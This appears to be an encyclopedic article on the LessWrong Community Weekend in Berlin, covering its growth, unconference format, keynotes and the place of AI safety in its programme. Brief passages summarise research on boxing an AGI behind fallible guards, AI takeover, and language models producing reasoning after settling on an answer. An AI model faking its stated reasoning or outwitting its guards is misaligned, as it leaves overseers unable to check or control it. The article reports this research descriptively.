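# AI safety and AI risk at the European LessWrong Community Weekend

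## What the Community Weekend is and how its programme is made

The LessWrong Community Weekend (LWCW) is a yearly gathering of European rationalists in Berlin. Rationalists here are the people around LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning well and the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, who try to hold more accurate beliefs and make better decisions. The first weekend took place in April 2014. Since 2015 the organisers have held every in-person edition at a youth hostel by the Wannsee, a lake on Berlin's south-western edge. Participants sleep, eat and talk there for three or four days, and they supply most of the programme themselves, from lectures on decision theory to board games and swimming. On its page *LessWrong Rationality Meetup Berlin*, the Berlin Rationalist Community describes the weekend as a blend of conference, networking event and family gathering.

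Volunteers run the event. The Berlin meetup group organised the first two editions, and from the 2016 edition until at least 2020 the invitations carried the name of a registered association, LessWrong Deutschland e.V. The arrangement has been fragile. The *LessWrong Community Weekend 2020 Announcement* (2020) offered a free ticket to anyone who would commit to being main organiser the following year, a post the organisers had to fill anew each year. Later that year, Linda Linsefors wrote in *Online LessWrong Community Weekend* (2020) that the usual organisers were tired of doing all that work unpaid. She asked for donations, half to pay past organisers retroactively and half as a bounty for future ones.

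A gathering about reasoning attracts people who worry about AI because LessWrong grew partly out of that worry. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. Around 2001 he set up a mailing list called SL4 for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to extend human abilities. According to *History of Less Wrong*, the site's own account, he was often exasperated by how badly, in his view, the others on the list reasoned. He tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. He then largely stopped posting there to work on AI safety directly, and later taught rationality at length in blog posts. Those posts became the seed material for the new forum in February 2009, according to the same account, and some of its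 first users came from SL4. Readers who came for the lessons in reasoning therefore found the arguments about AI in the same place, often by the same author.

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, by technical or political means. AI alignment is the part of this work that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. An existential risk, the gravest kind under discussion, is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which began in 2012 as a spin-off of MIRI, teaches reasoning techniques in workshops, and several of its exercises have been used in Berlin. Effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good, overlaps heavily with the rationalist community, and the Berlin group has run EA meetups alongside its own.

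### From forty people to a whole hostel

The first weekend was small. Early in 2014, John and Tristan, in *European Community Weekend in Berlin*, invited people to a hostel in the city, where the group had booked thirty beds and one conference room. They closed the list at slightly over 40 people. In *European Community Weekend 2014 Retrospective*, John, Tristan, Alexander and colleagues (2014) reported that they had expanded the event to 25% above its planned maximum and still turned many applicants away, and that demand had exceeded even their 90% confidence intervals.

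The move to Wannsee in 2015 raised the limit to 80. All 80 places were taken, but six people didn't come and gave no notice. The 74 who attended came from 16 countries, according to Alexander, Anne, Christian and colleagues (2015) in *European Community Weekend 2015 - Followup*. In *European Community Weekend 2016*, Nino, Christian and colleagues (2015) planned 100 places for the next edition. The organisers announced 150 participants in 2023. In 2024 they announced more than 250 and took over the entire hostel (*LessWrong Community Weekend 2024*, 2024).

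| Year | Dates | Place | Size | Regular ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 11–13 April | Odyssee Hostel, Berlin | 47 attended | €70 |
| 2015 | 12–14 June | Wannsee youth hostel | 74 attended | €150 |
| 2016 | 2–4 September | Wannsee | 100 planned | €150 |
| 2017 | 1–3 September | Wannsee | – | €150 |
| 2018 | 7–9 September | Wannsee | – | €150 |
| 2019 | 30 August–2 September | Wannsee | "the biggest one yet" | €200 |
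| 2020 | 11–13 September | online | about 120 expected | free |
| 2021 | 10–12 September | online | – | – |
| 2022 | 26–29 August | Wannsee | – | €150 |
| 2023 | 22–25 September | Wannsee | 150 announced | €200 |
| 2024 | 13–16 September | Wannsee, whole hostel | 250+ announced | – |
| 2025 | 29 August–1 September | Wannsee, whole hostel | 250+ announced | €250 |
| 2026 | 11–14 September | Wannsee, whole hostel | 250+ announced | €225–275 |

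A dash means that no figure was found. Only the first two sizes are counts of people who attended, and the 2014 count comes from a comment on the next year's invitation, *European Community Weekend 2015*. The later figures are planned places, sign-ups or round numbers from advance publicity, so "250+" is not a headcount. The overall trend is still clear.

The weekend ran from Friday to Sunday until 2018. LessWrong Deutschland (2019) advertised that year's edition as "an entire day longer", and the in-person weekends have lasted until Monday ever since. At Wannsee the ticket covers meals and a bed in a shared room. Participants who can afford it may buy a more expensive supporter ticket, and the organisers use the surplus to help people who cannot pay the normal price.

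The two online years complicate the numbering. In February 2020 the organisers announced an ordinary four-day weekend at Wannsee for that September. The event held that year, the first of the Covid-19 pandemic, was instead a free three-day one on the chat platform Discord and various video services, with Linsefors as the contact. A new team, from Cologne and a few other places, repeated the format in 2021 and called it the eighth year in *Online LessWrong Community Weekend*. When the weekend returned to Wannsee in 2022, its organisers spoke of their seventh year, which is correct only if both online editions are left out. They then called 2023 the tenth, a count that includes both. The later count is still used, so the thirteenth weekend, in 2026, was the eleventh held in person, assuming it went ahead as announced.

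Attendees have to apply. In 2014 an e-mail was enough, as long as there was room. For the 2016 edition, Nino and colleagues told a hesitant reader that offering content, such as a short talk, would improve the chances of a late sign-up. LessWrong Deutschland's *European Community Weekend 2018 Announcement* (2018) had a separate form on which applicants could submit a contribution to support their application. For the in-person event planned for 2020, the organisers wrote that they selected people by attitude, ideas for contributing and shared interests, such as rationality, effective altruism and transhumanism. Competition for places is mild. The organisers expected about a fifth more applicants than places in 2022, and about one and a half applications per place in 2025 and 2026. They ask for a few hundred words at most, and nobody has to run a session.

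### How the programme comes about

The weekend is an unconference, an event whose participants run the sessions themselves and propose them shortly before or during the event. It was not fully an unconference at the start. In 2014 it had one conference room and a semi-structured Saturday programme, with a workshop on forming habits, an introduction to meditation and a session on clicker training. Anyone who wanted to add something wrote to Tristan. The talks were well received, but John and colleagues found that their audience asked so many questions that the talks took up much of the half-hour breaks, leaving less time for conversation, the main point of the gathering.

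So in 2015 the organisers ran sessions in parallel and left participants more time to fill as they liked. They also set aside five hours for lightning talks of about five minutes each, which anyone could give. Forty of the 74 participants answered the survey afterwards, and 26 of them thought the amount of content was just right. But seven respondents wished it had been easier to tell what was happening when and where, which tied with the flimsy name tags as the most common complaint.

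The public descriptions from 2019 onwards show a procedure that addresses that complaint, though the complaint may not have prompted it. On Friday afternoon the organisers put up a shared set of wall-sized planners, and by Saturday morning the participants have filled them with sessions. There were four planners and "50+" sessions in both 2019 and 2022. The organisers announced six planners and more than 100 sessions for 2023 and 2024, and twelve planners and more than 100 sessions for 2025. People prepare most of the sessions at home and invent a few on the spot. The programme runs from early morning until late at night on Saturday and Sunday, continuing after the closing ceremony on Sunday afternoon. For 2026 the organisers replaced the wall planners with a digital schedule, which participants could fill in shortly before the weekend and throughout it. The online editions had similarly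 used a shared calendar that opened on the Monday before.

In an invented example, a software engineer from Vienna applies in May and mentions that she could give an introduction to AI alignment for beginners. The organisers accept her, perhaps partly because of the offer, but nobody asks for an abstract. On Friday afternoon she sees on Saturday's planner that a seminar room is free at two o'clock and writes in her title. Another participant has already booked a different room at that hour for a breathing class, and a third later adds a discussion of nuclear fusion. After breakfast on Saturday, people read the planner on the wall and choose, and twelve come to her session. One of them disagrees with her about nearly everything and adds a debate to Sunday's planner. Under the 2026 procedure she would have typed her session in before leaving Vienna, but the rest could have happened the same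 way.

The share of AI in the programme depends on who comes and what they feel like offering. No committee sets a quota for it, or for meditation or dancing. There may be no introduction to alignment one year if the engineer stays at home, or five if five people like her come. A change in the share of AI from one year to the next therefore need not reflect a change of policy.

The organisers have some influence because they choose the keynote, a talk by an invited speaker that they announce in advance and schedule for everyone. *European Community Weekend 2017* (Ackermann, 2017) describes a keynote and some pre-planned content, with participants filling most of the schedule. *LessWrong Community Weekend 2018 Keynote by Katja Grace on AI alignment* (Ackermann, 2018) announces a speaker from MIRI for the 2018 event. A tally of titles would miss that a keynote on AI is scheduled for the whole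 gathering for an hour, whereas a session on the planner competes with others held at the same time.

The organisers' other, less precise way to shape the programme is through admissions. They prefer applicants with an interest in effective altruism or transhumanism, which probably brings in more people with something to say about AI. In recent years they have also sought out people who don't fit the typical profile, which may have the opposite effect. Chance also affects the programme. In 2024 the weekend fell on the same dates as EAGx Berlin, a regional effective altruism conference, because conference venues were scarce. The organisers offered a €150 bed-and-breakfast ticket to people who wanted to sleep at Wannsee and spend their days at EAGx. Those who took it missed the daytime programme, and they may have included some of the people most likely to host AI sessions. The number who took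 it has not been published.

### What survives of the programme

In 2022 the organisers decided not to record sessions for later publication or hold any part of the event online, arguing that much of the weekend's value comes from personal contact. That is a reasonable choice for a gathering of this kind, but it means that sessions at Wannsee, including talks on alignment, usually leave no record beyond the memories of those who attended.

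No complete programme for any edition appears to be public. In 2020 and 2021, when the event was online, participants entered their sessions in a shared calendar each year on the scheduling service Teamup, but no archived copy of either calendar has turned up. How much of those two programmes dealt with AI is therefore unknown, although the dates, the platforms and, for 2020, the approximate number of participants are on record.

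Most of the surviving record is publicity. The announcements often include a list of sessions from previous years, which the organisers picked to show variety and attract applicants. A title on such a list is decent evidence that a session of that sort took place, but the lists don't give the year, speaker or attendance. If a list of twenty sessions includes none on AI, that is weak evidence about a programme of a hundred. The two organisers' reports, on 2014 and 2015, are better evidence because they describe events that had already happened, but they cover the smallest editions. A few participants have also written about their own weekends.

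Some of the talk about AI would not have appeared on a planner. When the organisers advertised the new location in 2015, they listed among its attractions a morning hike in the nearby forest "while discussing AI".

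## 2014 to 2019: rationality training first, AI in a few talks

People who wrote about the first weekend, in April 2014, describe lessons in managing one's own mind. John and Tristan had advertised habits, meditation and clicker training, and workshops on learning, memory and quick numerical estimates were added before the event. Nobody announced a session on AI, and these accounts don't mention one. On the evening the weekend ended, Gunnar (2014) asked the other attendees what they thought of it in *European Community Weekend in Berlin Impressions Thread*, and several answered in detail.

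The teacher of the memory workshop read single English words aloud for people to link in vivid mental images. One listener pointed out that this works badly when many in the audience aren't native English speakers, and suggested slides. In the workshop on learning, audience member Kaj Sotala, a Finnish LessWrong writer who had published on AI risk, argued that feedback can come too quickly, and he posted his references afterwards. He also thought Sunday morning was a poor time for meditation because people were most sleep-deprived then.

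### Fermi estimates and forecasting

The workshop on estimates is the one most closely connected with later discussions of AI. A Fermi estimate, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, is a rough calculation of an unknown quantity from factors that are easier to guess. For example, the number of hairdressers in Berlin can be estimated from the city's population of about 3.7 million. If each person gets six haircuts a year, that makes about 22 million haircuts. A hairdresser who does ten a day on 220 days a year does 2,200, so Berlin needs about 10,000 hairdressers. The true figure could well be half or twice that, but it's unlikely to be 500.

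The method works as well as it does because errors in separate guesses partly cancel. If three guesses are each typically off by a factor of two and all the errors push the answer the same way, it will be off by a factor of eight. If the errors are independent, the answer will typically be off by a factor of only about 3.3 (two to the power of the square root of three).

A speaker whom the participants call Oliver taught this in 2014 and advised splitting each estimate into several smaller predictions. Teams then competed under a short time limit. Sotala found the contest so draining that he mostly watched his team, and another participant noticed people reading ahead on the printed question sheets.

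Forecasters split their questions in the same way. To find the probability of an event that needs three steps, they can estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, then multiply the estimates (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2). Forgetting that assumption usually makes the result too low, because whatever makes the first step happen often helps with the second. Forecasters also state how unsure they are and check later, as the organisers had done with their own sign-ups. In a Fermi contest the right answer goes up on the screen a minute later, but someone forecasting when a machine will surpass people at most tasks may wait decades for the result, and so gets little practice.

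In the surviving record of 2014, the item closest to AI itself is "Unfriendly Natural Intelligence", a post published two days after the event by Gunnar Zarncke, who had opened the impressions thread. On LessWrong, an "unfriendly" AI meant a very capable one whose goals give it reason to do people great harm, whether or not it hates anyone. The example in the LessWrong Wiki's *Unfriendly artificial intelligence* is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that is indifferent to humanity and whose only goal is more paperclips. Zarncke's title applies the adjective to natural minds. The post links to the impressions thread, so it is probably connected with the weekend, but whether the idea grew out of a conversation there is unconfirmed.

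### Fewer lectures, more conversation

Sotala's main complaint was that he never got a proper chance to talk to some of the other attendees. Lectures and workshops took up most of the waking hours and left him too tired to socialise. He asked the organisers to put social activities first, and to stop any lecturer after 25 minutes unless the audience then got something to do. He most enjoyed a "Socratic dialogue", an unscheduled, moderated philosophical discussion that he found going on in his hostel room on Friday night. The organisers liked it just as much, according to *European Community Weekend 2014 Retrospective*.

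Others in the thread agreed with him about the balance but disagreed about questions from the audience. Phil said that low-value questions had derailed many of the talks, and that he had stopped two such discussions himself on the Sunday. Another participant thought that a speaker who gives too little support for a claim should hear about it on the spot, because critical discussion is a central part of rationalism. Phil answered that neither speaker nor audience can look up references during a talk. A third participant noted that, with one room and one programme, almost everybody went to everything, and the few who skipped a workshop had nobody to talk to.

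The parallel sessions of 2015 dealt with most of this. People could leave a lecture and find company, and a lecturer could spend an hour on something difficult without requiring everyone to attend. The second effect probably mattered more for AI, because a technical talk that interests a quarter of the participants is easier to justify when the rest can go to something else, such as a relating game. The short talks also took up more of the program. In 2014 there were ten slots and too few volunteers, so some speakers took ten minutes instead of five. A year later the short talks filled five hours.

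### The 2015 programme

Michael Valentine Smith of CFAR, known as Val, gave the 2015 keynote. The organisers' follow-up, *European Community Weekend 2015*, lists his talk first among the highlights but does not give its topic. It was more likely about reasoning technique than AI, but this is only a guess based on his employer.

Sotala, who had criticised long lectures, returned with a four-hour workshop in which participants practised in groups after a short introduction. The subject was CFAR-style debugging, which treats a recurring problem in one's life much as a programmer treats a fault in code. For example, someone who keeps putting off a particular kind of e-mail describes the last few occasions to the group. The others ask what happened just before, until they find a cause: perhaps each of those e-mails needs a decision that the person hasn't made. Then they settle on a small change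 with a definite trigger, such as "when I close one of these without answering, I write down the decision it needs". They imagine that the plan has failed a week later, ask what the most likely reason would be, and revise the plan. The workshop covered procrastination and similar problems, not AI, although Sotala was among the people in Berlin best equipped to lecture on AI risk.

The organisers also praised a longer, more technical talk introducing modern decision theory, by a speaker they name only as Vadim. In the survey afterwards, four of the 40 respondents named this talk when asked what they had really liked, compared with 13 for the lightning talks, eight for Smith's keynote and six for the blanket fort.

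These figures are a weak measure of what people thought of either talk. The question was open, so a respondent who admired the decision theory talk but answered "the other participants" isn't counted among its admirers. Everyone could hear the keynote, while the decision theory talk probably competed with other sessions. Four enthusiasts out of an audience of fifteen would be a good result, but the organisers didn't publish the size of the audience. Three people wanted more CFAR-like techniques or debugging next time. More AI isn't on the published list of wishes, but the organisers left out any wish shared by fewer than three people.

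One participant listed machine learning and the future of humanity among the topics of conversation that weekend, along with artificial languages, lucid dreaming and parenting.

### Newcomb's problem, and why decision theory counted as alignment research

Decision theory studies what makes a choice rational, given what the chooser believes and wants. The standard answer is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability given the choice. "Given the choice" can mean two things, and the physicist William Newcomb invented a puzzle in which the two meanings recommend different choices. The philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

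A player faces two boxes. A transparent one contains $1,000, and an opaque one contains either $1 million or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before the game, a predictor with an excellent record put the million in the opaque box only if he predicted that she would take only that box. The contents of both boxes are now fixed.

Evidential decision theory treats her choice as evidence about what is in the box. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, taking one box is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000, or $900,000. Taking both is worth 0.1 × $1,000,000 plus $1,000, or $101,000. By this calculation, taking one box is better whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

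Causal decision theory evaluates a choice only by what it can cause. The million is already there or it isn't, and the player can no longer affect the probability *q* that it is. Taking one box is worth *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is, so she should take both. The problem with this view is that people who follow it mostly get $1,000, while people who don't mostly get $1,000,000. Its defenders reply that the predictor has decided to reward irrational people.

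Evidential decision theory also has problems. Suppose smoking were harmless, and a single gene caused both a taste for cigarettes and cancer. Smoking would then be evidence that a person had the gene, but quitting would not change their genes. Evidential decision theory still seems to recommend quitting.

By 2015, Yudkowsky and other writers on LessWrong had spent years on a third approach, in which the player should choose as if she were settling the output of her whole decision procedure. The predictor has modelled that procedure, so if its output is "one box", the million will be there. The gene doesn't depend on any model of the procedure, so she may smoke. Most people on LessWrong wanted both of these answers. The weakness was that the approach required working out what else would be different if a fixed piece of reasoning had come out otherwise, and there was no general mathematical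 account of that.

Newcomb's problem is mostly a curiosity for humans, since nobody can predict them as well as the problem requires. But anyone with a copy of a computer program can run it beforehand and see what it does, so an AI could face a predictor like Newcomb's in ordinary dealings with people or other programs.

MIRI, whose research agenda then included decision theory, worked on the theory of AI systems more advanced than any that existed. The outline of a talk in MIRI's *AI Alignment* begins with the claim that coherent decisions imply a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. It then covers agents that have a suspend button and agents that keep their goals stable while they modify themselves. Decision theory is relevant to self-modification because an agent may have reason to change its own decision rule. An agent that follows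 causal decision theory and expects to meet Newcomb's predictor next week has a reason to rewrite itself today into an agent that takes one box, because the rewriting will cause the predictor to put the million in. It would then no longer follow the decision rule its designers gave it. To know what a self-modifying system will do in the long run, designers need to know which rules it would leave unchanged.

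How much this helps depends on whether advanced AI resembles the agents in the theory. A neural network learns its behaviour from data, without an engineer writing in a decision rule, so a sceptic may doubt that results about ideal agents apply to it. In MIRI's favour, a system that is good at achieving its aims must somehow choose between actions, and people who don't understand good choices even in a toy case with two boxes are poorly placed to check its choices. Vadim's talk introduced participants to a subject that MIRI's researchers were then working on, whether or not AI came up.

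### The later keynotes

It is unknown whether the 2016 weekend had a keynote and who gave the one planned for 2017. Nino and colleagues mentioned long talks and workshops in their 2016 invitation but no keynote, while Ackermann promised a keynote for 2017 but didn't name the speaker. No participant's account of an AI session at any weekend from 2016 to 2019 has turned up. One person who attended in 2017 remembered "broad ranges of topics" in a comment under the 2018 invitation but didn't list them.

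For 2018 the organisers chose Katja Grace to speak on AI risk. Ackermann's announcement introduced her as someone with an insider's perspective from MIRI, who would give a personal and professional view of past and future efforts to prevent existential risk from AI. The announcement is the only evidence that she spoke. The interviewer in *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021), an episode of the AI risk research podcast AXRP, described her work at AI Impacts in more detail. She had surveyed AI researchers about when they expected superhuman AI, collected data on how fast AI tends to progress, and looked for weak points in arguments that AI could be catastrophic. If the Berlin talk resembled that work, the audience heard as much about forecasting as about alignment, from someone who took the risk seriously and also tested the case for it. The other sessions that Ackermann picked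 out that year were on game theory, meditation, attachment theory and improvised theatre.

In June 2019, *LessWrong Community Weekend 2019 Keynote* (Ackermann, 2019) announced a talk by Wanja Wiese, a philosopher and mathematician, titled "From Predictive Engines to Conscious Machines and Uploading?" The abstract survives, so readers can follow the argument, but the announcement is again the only evidence for the talk.

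Wiese started from predictive processing, a theory in cognitive science according to which the brain constantly predicts its own sensory signals from an internal model of the world. If someone lifts a nearly empty milk carton that she believes is full, her arm flies up because her brain predicted a heavier carton. The brain can respond to this error in two ways. It can revise the model (the carton is empty), which is perception, or it can move the arm until the signals fit the prediction, which is action.

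Predictive processing is a kind of computation, and computation can run on silicon as well as in nerve cells. If certain forms of it are enough for consciousness, then conscious machines are possible, and people could in principle upload their minds to a computer and outlive their bodies. In the abstract, Wiese left open whether they are enough. Even if the brain mechanisms behind consciousness carry out predictive processing, that processing may not be sufficient. The same mechanisms also belong to a living body that has to keep itself alive, and a critic can say that this is the part that matters, or that a simulated mind is no more conscious than a simulated storm is wet. Wiese ended by asking whether the upload would be the same person as the original, and how real that person was to begin with, if the experience of being "me" is the result of an inference the brain has evolved to make.

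This keynote about artificial minds would have appealed to the transhumanists among the participants, but machine consciousness is a separate subject from alignment. Whether a machine has experiences affects what people might owe it, while alignment concerns only what the machine does. The paperclip maximiser is dangerous even if it feels nothing, and a conscious machine might do exactly what its designers hoped.

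Ackermann also offered applicants little on AI elsewhere in the 2019 programme. The sessions named in the same announcement covered rationality techniques, acrobatic yoga, authentic relating, unusually cost-effective altruism, and whether a dragon could hover.

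## 2020 to 2026: AI safety sessions and invited speakers

The organisers of the 2025 weekend listed 35 examples of activities from earlier schedules. Two have AI in their titles, "AI safety Q&A" and "How to handle fear of AI Doom". "Doom" is rationalist shorthand for human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and the second session was apparently about living with that prospect rather than preventing it.

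Two in 35 is about 6%, but a promotional list can't show how much of the programme was about AI. Some examples stand for a single session and others for an annual event, such as the lightning talks, which could include any number of short talks on AI. "Value drift in EA", about people gradually losing their commitment to altruistic aims, may have touched on AI careers.

Both AI session titles date from before 2025. Henry Prowbell (2023), one of the organisers, included almost the same list in *LessWrong Community Weekend 2023*, which opened applications on 1 May 2023. The organisers reused it in 2024 and 2025 with tiny changes. So if the list is accurate, both sessions had taken place by 2022. The 2022 announcement, *Less Wrong Community Weekend 2022, open for application!* (2022), gives six examples, including discussions of EA community building but nothing on AI. The AI sessions may have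 been new that year, but six examples are too few to tell.

The reuse of the list is a bigger problem than the missing dates. The organisers published it less than six months after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, then barely changed it for two years. The list would therefore look the same even if participants had offered three times as many AI sessions in 2023 and 2024 as before.

For 2026 the organisers wrote a new list of 18 titles. They put it next to a screenshot of the 2025 schedule, so the titles probably come from that year. None mentions AI. The closest is "Approaches to Radical Human Intelligence Augmentation", since some people who worry about AI hope that more intelligent humans would have a better chance of solving alignment, though others want augmentation for its own sake. The change from two in 35 to none in 18 is weak evidence of a decline. If AI still made up two in 35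 sessions, a random selection of 18 would include none on AI about a third of the time, though the organisers didn't choose at random.

No participant's account of a session on alignment, forecasting or AI careers between 2020 and 2026 has been found. The organisers' lists for these years include no session on forecasting or careers.

### An arguing contest in 2024

One participant described a September 2024 session, "Steelmanning the devil", in *Piling bounded arguments*. Each player had to steelman an opinion they strongly disagreed with, which means defending its strongest version, while a partner attacked it. A valid argument earned one point, an unconvincing one earned half a point, and a fallacy lost the player a point. Players chose the opinions themselves, and the write-up doesn't mention AI among them.

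The participant won by making one decent argument and then defeating every objection to it, but thought afterwards that this method shouldn't have convinced anyone. Each successful reply feels like a victory, but it only restores the argument to the strength it had before the objection.

When judging arguments about AI risk, it is easy to mistake a good answer to an objection for a new argument. Suppose a listener gives a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, to the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe this century. One argument doubles her odds to 2 to 4, or 33%. She then raises three objections, and the speaker answers all of them well. Her probability should still be at most 33%. If she counted each answer as a new argument of the same strength, she would double the odds three more times, to 16 to 4, or 80%. The same error can equally inflate a listener's confidence that AI is harmless.

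The participant enjoyed the contest but doubted that it improved anyone's reasoning, partly because the players didn't share tips afterwards. The players also committed more of the familiar fallacies than the participant had expected from rationalists.

### Keynote speakers from 2022 to 2024

No keynote is on record for the two online years. The organisers announced five keynote speakers between 2022 and 2025. Two of them had worked for MIRI, but none of their announced topics was AI safety, unlike Katja Grace's in 2018.

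Duncan Sabien was the speaker for 2022. According to LessWrong's *Community Page*, the organisers announced this on 4 April. They introduced Sabien as someone who worked at MIRI and had been director of curriculum at CFAR. In the later call for applications, they left out MIRI and mentioned some essays and the CFAR handbook, which Sabien had largely prepared. They also gave the talk's title, "The moments that matter", but no abstract, so it is unclear from the call whether the talk was about AI. LessWrong also lists a one-day workshop on applied rationality that Sabien offered in Berlin on 29 August, the day the weekend ended.

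Malcolm Ocean followed in 2023. He had created the productivity app Complice, later renamed Intend, and had written about trust, habits and mindfulness for over a decade. *LessWrong Community Weekend 2023 Updates* (Prowbell, 2023) lists the provisional title of his talk as "First-Person Research in Trust & Truth" and does not connect the talk with AI.

For 2024 the organisers invited Anna Riedl, a cognitive scientist who studies rationality under radical uncertainty, which they described as a subject between psychology, economics, neuroscience and AI. Under radical uncertainty, a person can't list all the possible outcomes, so she can't give each one a probability. For example, someone estimating the risk from AI can multiply the probabilities of the steps she has thought of, but the risk may depend on a step that nobody has thought of.

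The announced title was "Rationality and Relevance Realization: Metarationality and Generative Rationality" (*Fully booked*, 2024). Relevance realisation is a term used by the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, with whom Riedl was working. It refers to how a mind picks out the few things that matter from far more information than it could examine. Early AI researchers faced a version of this problem. A robot that moves a cup has to work out what else has changed (the spoon in the cup has moved too, but the colour of the wall is the same), and it can't do this by checking every fact it knows. The talk was therefore probably closer to AI than Ocean's was, but relevance realisation isn't a theory of how to make AI safe, and whether Riedl discussed AI risk is unknown.

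### Michael Levin and Kaj Sotala in 2025

One of the two keynote speakers in 2025 was Michael Levin, a biology professor who was scheduled to speak online. He studies the electrical signals between cells, which he regards as a kind of distributed intelligence. Researchers have induced frogs to regrow limbs by changing these signals. Levin also helped to discover xenobots, small living robots made from frog skin cells. His work raises the question of what can count as intelligent, as Wanja Wiese's 2019 keynote did for consciousness, but the organisers didn't mention AI when they introduced him.

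They introduced the other speaker, Kaj Sotala, as a "rationalist writer, AI safety researcher, cognitive science communicator and fiction writer". He had already attended the first weekend and taught debugging at the second. In his own profile, however, Sotala writes that he formerly did research for MIRI and for what is now the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent extreme suffering in the future, including suffering caused by AI. He now makes his living as an emotion coach and writer.

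The announcement did not include the title of Sotala's talk, and no listener's account of it has been found. On 28 September, four weeks after the weekend, he published an essay called "Solving the problem of needing to give a talk", but it is unclear from the title which talk he meant. His three LessWrong posts in August, the last of them on the morning the weekend began, were about cover-ups, emotional problems and defensiveness. A speaker's past or present work as an AI safety researcher is therefore not enough to show that their talk in Berlin was about AI safety.

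Sotala's written work on AI goes back much further. In 2013, he and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wrote *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*. It surveys proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle roughly the full range of human intellectual tasks. Sotala called it the paper he was proudest of. It covers more than 250 references, and many LessWrong users commented on the drafts, according to the paper's discussion page on the forum. A journal version appeared in January 2015.

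They began from the view, held by many researchers at the time, that humanity would create AGI within 20 to 100 years. They then sorted the proposals by where the safety is supposed to come from:

- Society can act, and here the proposals run from ignoring the problem to regulating AGI or banning it.
- People can constrain an AGI from outside, for example by running it on a computer with no network connection.
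- Designers can build the AGI so that it is safe because of its own goals and structure, which is the approach closest to alignment.

These approaches fail in different ways. A ban has to hold everywhere, or the least careful developer will build the AI first. Confining an AI to a sealed computer depends on its guards, who may be less clever than the AI and have to act on what it tells them for it to be of much use. A safe design doesn't need guards, but its designers have to get the goals right and have some way of knowing that they did. Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that many of the proposals had serious problems or would achieve little, but that others were worth pursuing.

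### Minds made of parts

The organisers also mentioned Sotala's multiagent model of the mind, which treats a person as a collection of parts with their own beliefs and aims. It draws on Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy built on the same idea. For example, if a woman decides to apply for a job but hasn't sent the application three weeks later, the model's explanation is that one part of her wants the job, while another learned years ago that rejection is humiliating and is stopping her from risking it again. Arguing with herself about the job's advantages won't help much, because the second part never disputed them.

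This is mainly a model for understanding and helping people, but it also complicates alignment. An AI that learned the woman's goals from her behaviour would conclude that she doesn't want the job, while one that learned them from her words would conclude that she does. The agents in MIRI's decision theory have a single utility function, and it isn't obvious that she has one. One of Sotala's posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of alignment, deals with the problems of combining a person's preferences into a single set, and another deals with what multi-agent views of the mind imply for a takeover by AI.

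A critic could reply that an alignment method does not need to settle how the mind is built. It may be enough for the AI to ask the woman what she would want after thinking it over. But the difficulty remains, since the parts of her mind may disagree about that too.

### Sotala on language models

In early 2025 Sotala expected AGI to take decades or more, mainly because of the history of self-driving cars. After a robot car competition in 2007, many people thought the problem was solved in principle and needed only more engineering, but making the cars reliable took well over a decade. He argued that general AI hadn't even been solved in principle. He had given four leading language models a simple sliding-block puzzle, and each of them made an illegal move. The puzzle is now poor evidence, because later models can do far harder things. The point about reliability doesn't depend on the puzzle,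 though progress in software may be faster than it was for self-driving cars.

That summer, before the Berlin weekend, he read "Brain in a box in a basement", an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, and wrote that it was obviously correct. He felt that the way language models are had "lulled [him] into a false sense of safety", and explained that he had stopped thinking about the possibility that AGI might not come from language models. The human brain learns from far less data than they do, so a different design could too. This doesn't contradict what he had said about the cars, but anyone who judges the danger by the progress of language models would get little warning if the dangerous system were something else.

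Sotala also commented that year on how language models work. Anthropic's researchers had found that when its model Claude writes a rhyming couplet, it chooses the rhyme word first and then writes a line that leads to it. They also found that it sometimes starts from an answer to a sum and produces the steps afterwards. Sotala suggested that this kind of faked reasoning is a special case of the planning Claude does for rhymes. If he is right, it will be hard to train away the faking without also damaging a model's useful ability to plan, and reading a model's stated reasoning is a less reliable way to check on it.

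After the weekend, more of his writing was about AI. Of the 20 posts he published on LessWrong from August 2025 to early August 2026, seven have titles about AI, and all seven came after the keynote. In one of these, from October 2025, he returned to Newcomb's problem, this time with language models as the players and a "hostile telepath" as the predictor. According to the title, the models took one box, "except for the one that beat the predictor". That month Sotala also let copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 talk to each other. Such conversations can become repetitive, but in one the copies switched to writing fiction together instead.

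In December Sotala published an essay on how he was no longer sure that language models merely make up their reports of inner experience. He acknowledged in the title that the topic "is still confusing". The reports are open to doubt because models learn from vast amounts of text in which people describe their experiences, so they would produce similar descriptions whether or not anything in them corresponded to the words. A better test is to look for reports that match something researchers can measure inside the model and that the model couldn't have guessed from its training text. Even a perfect match wouldn't prove that the model feels anything, but it would be useful for safety because people could then learn something about a model's internal state by asking.

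### The 2026 programme

When the organisers opened applications for the September 2026 weekend, they named neither a keynote speaker nor an AI session. In *LessWrong Community Weekend 2026 applications are open* (2026), they wrote that "the whole event" would be participant-driven, whereas in 2024 they had said this only of most of the content. They may have decided to do without a keynote. But their early announcements don't reliably show who will speak, because in 2023 they confirmed Ocean a month after applications had opened, and their first notice for 2025 didn't mention Levin or Sotala. No later announcement of a 2026 speaker has turned up, nor has a participant's report of the weekend.

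## From the weekend into AI safety work: what participants report

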